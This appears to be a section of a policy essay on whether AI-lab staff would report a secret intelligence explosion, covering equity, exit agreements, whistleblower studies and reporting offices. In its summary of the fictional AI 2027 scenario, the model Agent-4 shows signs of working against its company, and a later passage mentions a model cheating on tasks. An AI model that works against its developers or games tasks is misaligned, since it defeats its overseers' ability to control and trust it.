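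Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first day, and can sell another 35 per cent after Anthropic reports its 2026 earnings. Further releases will follow over the next year. MarketWatch calculates from the prospectus, in *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), that current and former staff, directors and consultants could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, worth about $26 billion at the listing price, but nobody outside the company knows how many they sold.

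Waiting to sell was risky even without a scandal. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and $88.30 on the second, which cut the value of the staff equity by about $25 billion, or $4.7 million per employee. An employee could reasonably delay a warning until early 2027, when they can sell much more of their stock.

OpenAI is still private and does not have to publish a comparable total. In August 2026 it was reported to have bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff at a valuation of $852 billion, according to *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Outside investors bought $6.6 billion of staff shares in October 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2024. Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026.

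Because of the listing, many people at Anthropic can now sell some of their equity without asking the company, and they will be able to sell all of their vested equity within about a year. OpenAI staff still depend mainly on sales that the company arranges. Unvested equity gives staff at both companies a reason to stay.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI once threatened to take away equity that its staff had already earned. The public learned of this because of Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting there for two years. After announcing his resignation in April 2024, he wrote on the forum LessWrong on 11 May that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. The equity he expected to lose made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to AIWI.

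Six days later Kelsey Piper of Vox, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, reported that the exit agreement barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and from even admitting that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign or later broke the terms risked losing their vested equity. Bullock and Arnold (2025) note that the ban would have covered criticism based entirely on public facts. A clause reproduced in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* also made anyone who broke the agreement liable for all damages the company might incur.

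OpenAI appears to have used such terms since 2017. More than 500 former employees may have signed. They had also promised not to mention the agreement, so almost nobody outside the company knew about it for seven years.

The company backed down quickly once the terms were public, contacting Kokotajlo within three hours of the Vox article. The next day, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologised for the provision and said he had not known about it. Documents leaked to Vox a few days later showed that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*.

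In a memo to former staff, OpenAI confirmed that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit agreement. It also released them from their non-disparagement clauses, except mutual ones, and removed the clause from its standard exit papers. Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity, but he could not have known that he would when he refused to sign.

In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators. They also objected that staff had to give up any right to a government reward for reporting. Five senators wrote to Altman that month to ask for proof that the company had removed such terms. It is not publicly known whether the SEC took any action.

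Anthropic had used similar non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that the company had begun removing them on 1 June and would not enforce existing ones. According to AIWI, by January 2026 the Future of Life Institute had given Anthropic full marks in its safety index for stating that such agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored 7 out of 10, while Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies scored zero because they had disclosed no such protection.

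The dispute is strong evidence that an AI company used equity to keep former staff quiet, but weaker evidence that the threat of losing it suppressed warnings. Nearly all departing staff seem to have signed the exit terms before Kokotajlo refused, but some of them probably had no criticism to make. The threat also concerned criticism more than secrets. Refusing the terms left Kokotajlo free to call OpenAI reckless, but not to publish figures on the pace of its research, because he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

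OpenAI changed its contracts voluntarily, and another company could still try terms like the old ones. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether the federal bills would treat canceling equity as retaliation. They want Congress to add a sentence saying that it is.

### Do stock options discourage reports?

The main study of equity and whistleblowing is *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016). It looks at how many stock options American companies had granted to ordinary employees, in cases where shareholders had sued the company for misreporting its finances. Fortune (2017) gives the sample as 663 firms sued between 1996 and 2011, while Posner (2016) gives it as 784 cases, presumably because shareholders sued some firms more than once.

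Firms accused of misreporting granted 14 per cent more stock options during the alleged misreporting than firms that nobody had accused. Their grants fell by 32 per cent after the misreporting stopped. Among the accused firms, those that no employee reported had granted options equal to 2.44 per cent of their stock, 78 per cent more than the 1.37 per cent at firms that a whistleblower exposed.

The pattern is consistent with managers using options to buy silence, but it has other possible explanations. A company with an inflated share price may find it easy to pay people in options, and staff at a fast-growing company may be happier and less suspicious. Sloan's published response, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (2016), calls the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects. The sample also leaves out frauds that never led to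 a lawsuit, which may include those where options were most effective at keeping employees quiet.

The study is an imperfect guide to AI companies. Financial misreporting usually props up the share price, so employees who expose it reduce the value of their own options. Exposing a research speed-up might instead raise that value. But staff at AI companies have far more equity at stake than most employees in the study could have had, and they could lose the unvested part whatever the share price. The study gives some reason to expect equity to discourage warnings, but no way to calculate by how much.

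### Do rewards encourage them?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent, more than auditors or the SEC. In 82 per cent of the cases where the employee's name was known, the employee reported being dismissed, quitting under pressure or losing significant responsibilities.

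The study compared health care with other industries to see whether money mattered. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep up to 30 per cent of the money recovered. Health-care companies receive a lot of government money, so their employees have a much better chance of this reward. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care and 14 per cent in other industries.

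That is a large difference, though nobody assigned companies to the two groups at random. Health-care staff may also find fraud easier to recognise, or feel more strongly about it because it can hurt patients. The finding makes it plausible that rewards would lead AI staff to report fraud more often. It offers little evidence about what they would do about a speed-up that broke no law, because none of the employees in the study faced that choice.

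### What a reward would be worth to an AI engineer

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of a penalty, but only if their original information led to a successful case. If an AI law paid on the same scale, the engineer with $4 million of unvested equity could expect the following.

| Penalty on the company | Award at 10% | Award at 30% | Share of the $4 million that the larger award would cover |
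|---|---|---|---|
| None, because the company broke no law | $0 | $0 | 0% |
| $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 | 7.5% |
| $13.3 million | $1.33 million | $4 million | 100% |
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million | 750% |

California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Even if the engineer were certain to receive $300,000, the award would compensate for only a 7.5 per cent chance of losing the equity. If the report had an even chance of leading to a fine, the award would compensate for less than a 4 per cent chance of that loss. Under the SEC's own rules, the engineer would receive nothing, because the penalties have to exceed $1 million.

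For now, the calculation is hypothetical. SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 provide no awards, and neither would the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the main federal bill. An AI employee could receive an award only through a more general law, for example if the company had misled investors or defrauded the government on a contract. A securities case against a company as large as Anthropic could bring a penalty of the size shown in the bottom row of the table.

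Compensation for retaliation would not close the gap either. The federal bill offers double back pay, which for a median Anthropic engineer who spent a year out of work would be roughly $480,000 to $620,000 if a court counted only the cash salary. A court recently held in *Shah v. Skillz* that stock options are not wages. Gitau and colleagues describe the law on unvested equity as unsettled and want Congress to explicitly include equity in double back pay.

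They also suggest accelerated vesting, which would give a whistleblower their unvested equity at once. For the engineer, this would turn a possible loss of $4 million into $4 million of vested shares. The employer would bear the cost, which would grow with the company's value. But the proposal rewards reports of legal violations, so it would not help someone reporting a lawful speed-up.

A fixed award would suit that case better. A government could pay a set amount for a confirmed report that a company had, say, doubled its research speed for several months without disclosing it. Linking the award to a penalty also gives people a reason to wait while the wrongdoing grows. Reducing the fixed award each month would encourage them to come forward early. The government would have to check claims carefully, since a few million dollars might tempt people to exaggerate.

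An employee might lose much less by reporting anonymously, but only if the company cannot trace the report. AIWI describes reports from February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that could read internal messages, email and documents. The team reportedly used it to compare news stories containing leaks with internal records and work out which employees had access to the leaked information.

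### Why some people speak anyway

Kokotajlo did not sign, even though he had a financial reason to. Jacob Coxon also gave up equity when he resigned from Anthropic, about ten weeks before the listing. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks warned of human extinction while still working there. These examples show that a large financial stake does not silence everyone, but we can't infer from them how many others it has silenced. Researchers who joined an AI company because they feared what AI might do may be less influenced by money than the employees in studies of accounting fraud.

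Wealth can also make people freer to speak. Economists often assume that losing half of one's wealth hurts about equally whatever the starting amount. On that assumption, losing 85 per cent, as Kokotajlo expected to, is like losing half 2.7 times. An Anthropic employee who had $44 million and lost half of it would go through only one halving, despite losing about eleven times as much money. The amount a person would have left matters most, so a listing that lets staff sell some shares could make warnings more likely even as it raises the value of what they could lose.

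Newly rich staff may instead leave. Palazzolo raised that possibility on the day of the listing in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* If they left, more people outside the company could afford to speak publicly, but their knowledge would soon go out of date. The newest recruits, whose equity has had the least time to vest, would make up more of the remaining staff.

Shareholders, including employees, also have a financial interest in avoiding disaster. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* argues that stopping fraud early protects a company's long-term value, so people who own stock should be more willing to report it. But the person who speaks takes most of the risk and receives little of the benefit. Suppose a warning lowered by one percentage point the chance of a disaster that would make Anthropic worthless. This would be worth about $2.3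 billion to all the holders of staff equity combined, but only $80,000 to the engineer with an $8 million gain. A 10 per cent chance of losing the unvested half of that gain is an expected loss of $400,000.

Staff also cannot easily use their shares to force the company to disclose more. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a share structure that gives a company owned by the co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. Employees receive a special class of shares that carries votes on only a few matters. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh the interests of people its conduct affects against those of its shareholders, but this duty does not require it to publish the pace of its research.

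Some of the strongest ties to a company are unrelated to equity. A researcher may admire the company's leaders, enjoy the status of working on the most advanced models and believe that leaving would hand the work to someone less careful. Speaking up can also end a career, which money does not replace. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won both of his legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but AIWI reports that he is still out of work. A large award might have helped him financially without making another employer willing to hire him.

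### How equity can change what staff believe

Equity can also affect how employees interpret evidence before they decide whether to speak. Someone whose savings depend on an AI company has a financial motive to believe that its leaders are competent and its safety measures adequate, so they may be sincere when they tell an evaluator that nothing is wrong. Selection could have a similar effect, since people who trust a company are more likely to join it, stay, and keep their shares.

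Employees with equity may readily notice faster research, or even exaggerate it, because it is good news for the company's owners. But their equity may make them slower to accept that the speed-up is dangerous or that the government ought to know about it. Rules against retaliation would not correct this bias, because they only help employees who think they have something to report.

Asking staff for measurements instead of opinions would reduce the influence of equity on their answers. Evaluators could also compare answers from staff with a lot of unvested equity and staff with little. If the two groups reported the same figures but disagreed about the danger, that would be a sign that equity was influencing their judgement, although they could also disagree because senior staff, who usually hold more equity, know more.

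## Whether a warning would come in time and be believed

An employee who accepts the risks and speaks up may still be too late, or may not be believed. Someone outside the company has to receive the report, check it and decide what to do, while its research continues.

### How long past whistleblowers took

The best evidence on timing comes from other industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri and Baker typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and how it came out. Where the sources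 were unclear, they gave a range. Seventeen of the 30 people suffered retaliation and another three may have, a rate of 57 to 67 per cent.

At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they exposed, and about four in five of those were mid-level employees or executives. At least 87 per cent seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. A third or more also bore a grudge, and 27 per cent had a financial motive. Speaking up harmed the careers of 43 to 57 per cent.

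At least 67 per cent of the whistleblowers made a first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, and in the 25 cases with enough information the average delay was also under a year. The wrongdoing itself usually lasted much longer, with a median of three years in the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date. The mean was about seven years, because two cases lasted 26 and 38 years. These durations count from the start of the wrongdoing, so they include time before the whistleblower noticed anything.

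The first report often wasn't enough. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83 per cent of the final ones went to someone outside it. At least 40 per cent of the whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on what they said.

The sample leaves out people who never reported the wrongdoing they discovered and people whose reports achieved nothing. It therefore can't show what share of witnesses speak up, and it probably makes whistleblowing look more effective than it is. The lists also favour famous cases. Only 13 per cent of the sample sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute partly to the fact that anonymous cases are less likely to become famous. They defend some of their other findings by citing studies without this bias, which also found that whistleblowers often have moral motives and tend to turn to outsiders over time.

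Ordinary cases may be shorter than three years, because a problem that a company fixed within a month would rarely make anyone famous. But another five cases of continuing wrongdoing had no known end date, and some of those may have been very long. With only 30 cases, the true share of whistleblowers who report within a year could easily be anywhere from about half to four-fifths.

Another reason to expect AI staff to be slower is that they may not understand what they are seeing. At least 90 per cent of the sample understood the general nature and scale of what their organisation was doing, whereas an infrastructure engineer who sees only usage logs might have the evidence for months before understanding it.

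### How little time there might be

Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates that, once AI has fully automated AI research, there is about a 60 per cent chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten. Up to a third of the people in Beri and Baker's sample may have taken over a year to make a first report. An AI employee who took that long would report the acceleration after those years of progress had already happened.

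Warnings are most useful while the acceleration is modest, because there is more time to respond and people are probably still doing enough of the work to slow it down. At that stage, however, staff may mistake the acceleration for an ordinary good year.

Some recent warnings about AI companies have had quick results. A week after Daniel Kokotajlo wrote about refusing OpenAI's exit agreement, the company promised not to take back vested equity. Jacob Coxon testified to the New York City Council less than four weeks after resigning from Anthropic. But neither case required measuring the pace of research. A copy of the contract was enough to prove the threat to equity, and OpenAI could remove that threat by changing its paperwork.

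The table gives two invented timetables for the same report of hidden acceleration. In the slower one, the employee hesitates, tells a manager and then has to look for someone outside the company who will listen. In the faster one, the company, the evaluators and the government have all prepared for such a report.

| Step | Without preparation | With preparation | What would save time |
|---|---|---|---|
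| An employee discovers that research has tripled in speed | Day 0 | Day 0 | Regular internal figures on pace could bring this date forward |
| Internal complaint | Month 2 | Week 1 | A written threshold and a direct channel to the board |
| Outside report | Month 6 | Week 2 | A right to go outside without waiting for the company's answer |
| Verification | Month 9 | Week 6 | Evaluators who already have access to the records |
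| Official action | Month 12 | Week 12 | Powers and triggers that lawmakers have set in advance |

Without preparation, the company makes three years of progress between discovery and official action, compared with about eight months with preparation. If research were ten times as fast, the figures would be ten years and a little over two years.

The outside report is probably the easiest step to make earlier. Many people understandably try their employer first, and a board that took the complaint seriously could stop a training run the same day. But if employees have to wait for the company's answer before reporting outside, the company can hold up that report for months by doing nothing. Letting staff report inside and outside at the same time would avoid this delay and keep the advantage of an internal complaint.

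Verification could also be much faster. METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic took eleven weeks, but METR had to learn how the company worked and choose what to measure. A resident team that already knew the company could check one specific claim much sooner. The Sunday Times took four weeks to question Mordechai Vanunu about Israel's nuclear weapons, without access to the plant.

Official action is the hardest step to shorten once a warning has arrived. Most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start, so lawmakers who waited for a confirmed report before writing a law would almost certainly be too late.

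An office that pays rewards can also discourage people from waiting. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the commission cut eight awards that year because the whistleblower had delayed unreasonably. An AI office would have to apply this rule leniently, since an employee who spends two months checking whether a speed-up is real may save the office from a false alarm.

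### A leak in the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how a warning might come out during an intelligence explosion. The story draws on forecasts and about 25 tabletop exercises. It is fiction, so it isn't evidence of what would happen, but it shows how one step could lead to the next.

In January 2027 a fictional company called OpenBrain has a model, Agent-2, that triples the pace at which the company improves its algorithms. OpenBrain decides not to release it. Only the immediate team, OpenBrain's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials and a number of Chinese spies know everything it can do. In May a defence contract requires staff to have security clearances, and the company sidelines or dismisses people who sympathise with AI safety, in case they blow the whistle. AI does so much of the work by then that losing them does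 the company little harm. Britain's AI safety institute learns nothing, because OpenBrain has promised to share models with it before deployment and counts only external use as deployment.

In September, OpenBrain's Agent-4 makes algorithmic research 50 times as fast. Safety researchers find signs that the model is working against the company and circulate an internal memo. In October, someone leaks the memo to the New York Times, and the public first learns of Agent-4. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders call for a pause. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of government officials and company managers.

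The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of the model. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The chief executive proposes extra safety training and monitoring so work can continue at "almost-full-speed". The story then splits into two endings, and the company slows down in only one.

In the story, the leak comes only after years' worth of algorithmic progress. Algorithms improve at 3 times the human-only pace in January, 4 times in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. If each rate lasts until the next one begins, OpenBrain makes more than nine years of algorithmic progress between the start of January and the end of September, with more than two-fifths of it in September alone. A leak at the end of August would have come after about five years of progress.

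The leaker is quick compared with Beri and Baker's sample, since the memo reaches the newspaper the month after the danger appears. But the memo is about a model that may have turned against its makers. For the eight months before that, people inside the company knew that research had at least tripled in speed, and none of them told the public. This seems plausible, because an employee has a much clearer reason to speak out about a dangerous model than about faster research.

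The story is more optimistic about whether a warning would be believed, because the public and Congress accept the memo almost at once. A real company might say that the memo was out of date or that its authors had misread a test. The scenario's dates are uncertain too. The team's median forecasts were later than 2027 even at publication, and in July 2025 it added another year and a half to its median date for an AI that could outperform the best human coders. By November 2026, though, Lifland's forecasting group expected that in 2027 a company would prefer AI to its entire research staff.

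### Why a true claim could sound like hype

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* imagines a researcher announcing on social media that an intelligence explosion has begun, and considers what evidence would persuade an interested member of the public. People have exaggerated AI's abilities so often that many readers would dismiss a claim such as "our AI is capable of massively speeding up research". The paper suggests that reports of an AI causing real harm might be a little more persuasive. Enormous data centres would prove little, because companies are building them anyway. Someone might work out that a company had far more computing power than its customers could be using, but that would require knowing how much each model needs and how heavily people use it.

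A company could also offer innocent explanations. If it held back its best model, it could say the model still cheated on too many tasks. If it moved or dismissed most of its researchers, it could say it wanted a smaller, more talented team.

The basic claim has become easier to believe since the post appeared in 2025, partly because METR has estimated that the pace at Anthropic has doubled. It may still be hard to persuade people of a further jump. An employee who said the true figure was now five times would be contradicting an official number, and some listeners would suspect the employee of trying to raise the value of their own shares.

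One commenter on the post suggested that a company could protect itself by arranging frequent fake leaks about intelligence explosions, so that nobody would believe a real one. The commenter had no evidence that any company had done this. Pranksters and attention-seekers could have the same effect without intending to.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a company is hiding a large acceleration. Suppose also that a dramatic post from a self-described employee has a 50 per cent chance of appearing if the company is hiding one and a 5 per cent chance if it isn't. Seeing such a post should raise the outsider's estimate to about 53 per cent. If fakes became so common that the post was equally likely either way, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent. Convincing logs are harder than a post for a real whistleblower to get out, but they are also harder to fake. If they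 have a 20 per cent chance of appearing when the company is hiding an acceleration and a 0.5 per cent chance when it isn't, seeing them should raise the estimate from 10 to about 82 per cent.

Another commenter thought a whistleblower would need proof, such as the results of a model's own research, logs of it working alone, or a lot of internal correspondence. The table shows what different records could prove.

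| Record | What it would help to prove | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Dated test scores for successive internal models | Progress has sped up | The company may have changed the tests |
| Logs of research agents | How much the agents do without help | Busy agents may achieve little |
| Division of computing power | The company has moved chips to research | One large training run can look the same |
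| Memo to senior managers | Leaders knew about the speed-up | The person who wrote it may be wrong |
| Work that no public model could produce | What the unreleased model can do | It reveals little about pace |

Dated scores are the most direct evidence of acceleration. Together with agent logs, they would make a strong case, especially if two people in different teams supplied them separately. The two dozen people who spoke to Axios in November gave reporters no such evidence. Work that only an unreleased model could have done is less direct evidence, but outsiders may be able to check it without trusting the person who sent it, as mathematicians can with a proof.

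Anyone can now use AI to produce a convincing fake log, so whoever receives a log should compare it with the company's own copy. A resident evaluator could do this in an afternoon. The employee might only need to tell the evaluator which chart to ask for and what it showed on a particular date. Not copying anything would also reduce the risk of a trade-secret claim.

The post's author later became somewhat more hopeful that staff could make a credible claim. The author advised anyone who might be in that position to decide in advance what they would need to see, whom they would contact and what would convince that person, and to have several backup plans. Preparing this way would save time and strengthen the claim. An employee who had already found a lawyer and agreed on a contact could report outside the company in days.

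### False alarms and honest disagreement

An employee can be sincere and still be wrong about the company as a whole. Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, five for writing code and five for waiting while an experiment runs. If AI makes the coding five times as fast, the cycle falls to six days, so research moves only about 1.7 times as fast. An employee describing the coding could honestly report a fivefold speed-up, while a colleague describing the whole cycle could honestly report less than a doubling.

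Staff can also agree on the facts but disagree about what to do. In *AI 2027*, each warning sign about Agent-4 could be a quirk of the tests, and researchers who have seen all the signs still disagree about whether to stop. Someone who receives a warning about a real company should not take such a disagreement as a sign that one side is lying.

Asking both sides for a prediction might help. A worried researcher might expect the next big improvement within six weeks, while a calmer colleague might expect it in four months. Six weeks later, outsiders would know much more about who was right. If research had already tripled in speed, though, about four months of progress at the old pace would have happened during the wait.

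False alarms can do damage because officials who have acted on a false report may ignore the next report. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often such reports succeed. Companies that expect to be punished whether or not they obey the rules have less reason to obey them.

How many false alarms an office can tolerate depends on how it first responds to a warning. If the warning is wrong, a confidential request for one set of records wastes a few days of work, whereas a single order to stop training could cost the company a fortune and ruin the office's reputation.

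### What a receiving office would need

The SEC's whistleblower programme gives some idea of the workload. In fiscal year 2024 the commission received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people, or one person for roughly every 530 tips. The other tips weren't necessarily false, because the SEC pays only for cases that end in a large penalty. Cases can also take years, so many of those 47 people had probably sent their tips in earlier years.

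The total is also inflated because two people sent about 14,000 of the tips, according to the law firm Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*. Excluding those tips, the SEC received around 11,000 in both 2023 and 2024, or about 230 for each person who received an award in 2024. In fiscal year 2025 the total rose to about 27,000, and the SEC traced some 12,000 of them to the same two people. That year, 48 people received awards.

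Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 employees sort these tips. If there were 40, each would have had about 625 to read in 2024, or two or three every working day. A tip about a complicated fraud can take much longer than that to understand. The commission can bar people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five in fiscal year 2025, but this does little to stop people who send thousands of tips without asking for money. AI will make it easier for more people to send that many.

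An office for AI insiders could be far smaller. If OpenAI and Anthropic had 11,000 staff between them and 1 per cent sent a report each year, it would receive 110 reports a year, and a dozen specialists could investigate each one properly. If the office also took complaints from the public, it would need a separate queue for people who could show they worked at an AI company, because complaints about chatbots would otherwise bury the most important reports.

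The specialists would need to know how to read a training log and what normal progress looked like at each company. They would also need the power to demand a company's own copy of a record within days, and computers secure enough to hold it. Working with resident evaluators would mean they didn't have to learn each company from scratch. The specialists should promptly tell the employee what they had done with the report, since many whistleblowers doubt that anyone will act.

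Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for such an office. They propose adequate staff, good computer security, anonymous reporting through a lawyer or a website, publicity and compulsory training so that employees know the office exists, and endorsements from officials and industry leaders. They also want a ban on retaliation, witness protection for people who are threatened, rewards set as a share of the penalty, and penalties large enough to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the law.

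The advice service Beri and Baker propose would be especially useful for hidden acceleration, because an adviser could help an unsure employee decide whether the evidence was strong enough to report and suggest what else to look for. Deciding whether to report is also stressful. They cite a study of 26 people who exposed drug companies, half of whom had stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

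They also warn that if a government introduced a very generous whistleblower programme all at once, companies might use it as an argument against audits. For anyone worried about hidden acceleration, losing audits would outweigh the benefits of the programme, because auditors and evaluators are best placed to confirm what a whistleblower reports.

### Who could act on a true report today

No such office exists in the United States. The nearest federal body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the part of the Commerce Department that assesses the safety of new AI models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, found that the center had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, that it had no permanent leader, and that it had stopped publishing its research.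 Two former officials said that it had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

CAISI could at least pass a report to the rest of the Commerce Department, which controls exports of advanced technology, or to the president's advisers. The warning would then reach powerful people quickly. But if the White House already knew about the speed-up and wanted to keep it secret, the employee would have warned the wrong people.

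New York has been the most eager to hear from staff. In September 2026 its attorney general, Letitia James, invited anyone with inside knowledge of unsafe or illegal AI development to report it through a confidential portal, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). In November she announced a unit to enforce the state's AI safety laws, which was still hiring at the time. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) says she will be able to sue large developers over false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. She would probably have no case against a company that had sped up lawfully and said nothing about it.

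From January 2027, a separate New York office will collect reports of critical safety incidents. The public will be able to file them too, and each report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher. These reports could draw attention to an accident inside a company, but fast research without an accident doesn't count as an incident.

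In California the evidence could be split between two offices. Staff report to the attorney general, while companies send their risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes. An official who read both might notice that a company had played down its speed-up, but only if one office shared what it had with the other. As in New York, members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes.

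The European AI Office is closer to what is needed, because it combines technical supervision with a reporting tool for insiders. Employees, contractors and shareholders can all use the tool (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026). But the office, too, would need evidence of a violation as well as evidence that AI development had accelerated.

An engineer at Anthropic could probably check a suspicion most quickly by talking to METR, which has people inside the company. But METR can't order the company to do anything, and the company can redact what METR publishes. The board could slow the research immediately, but it may have approved the secrecy. A journalist could publish within weeks but couldn't demand the records. The engineer might reasonably approach more than one of them, but California's whistleblower laws may not protect a report to METR or a journalist.
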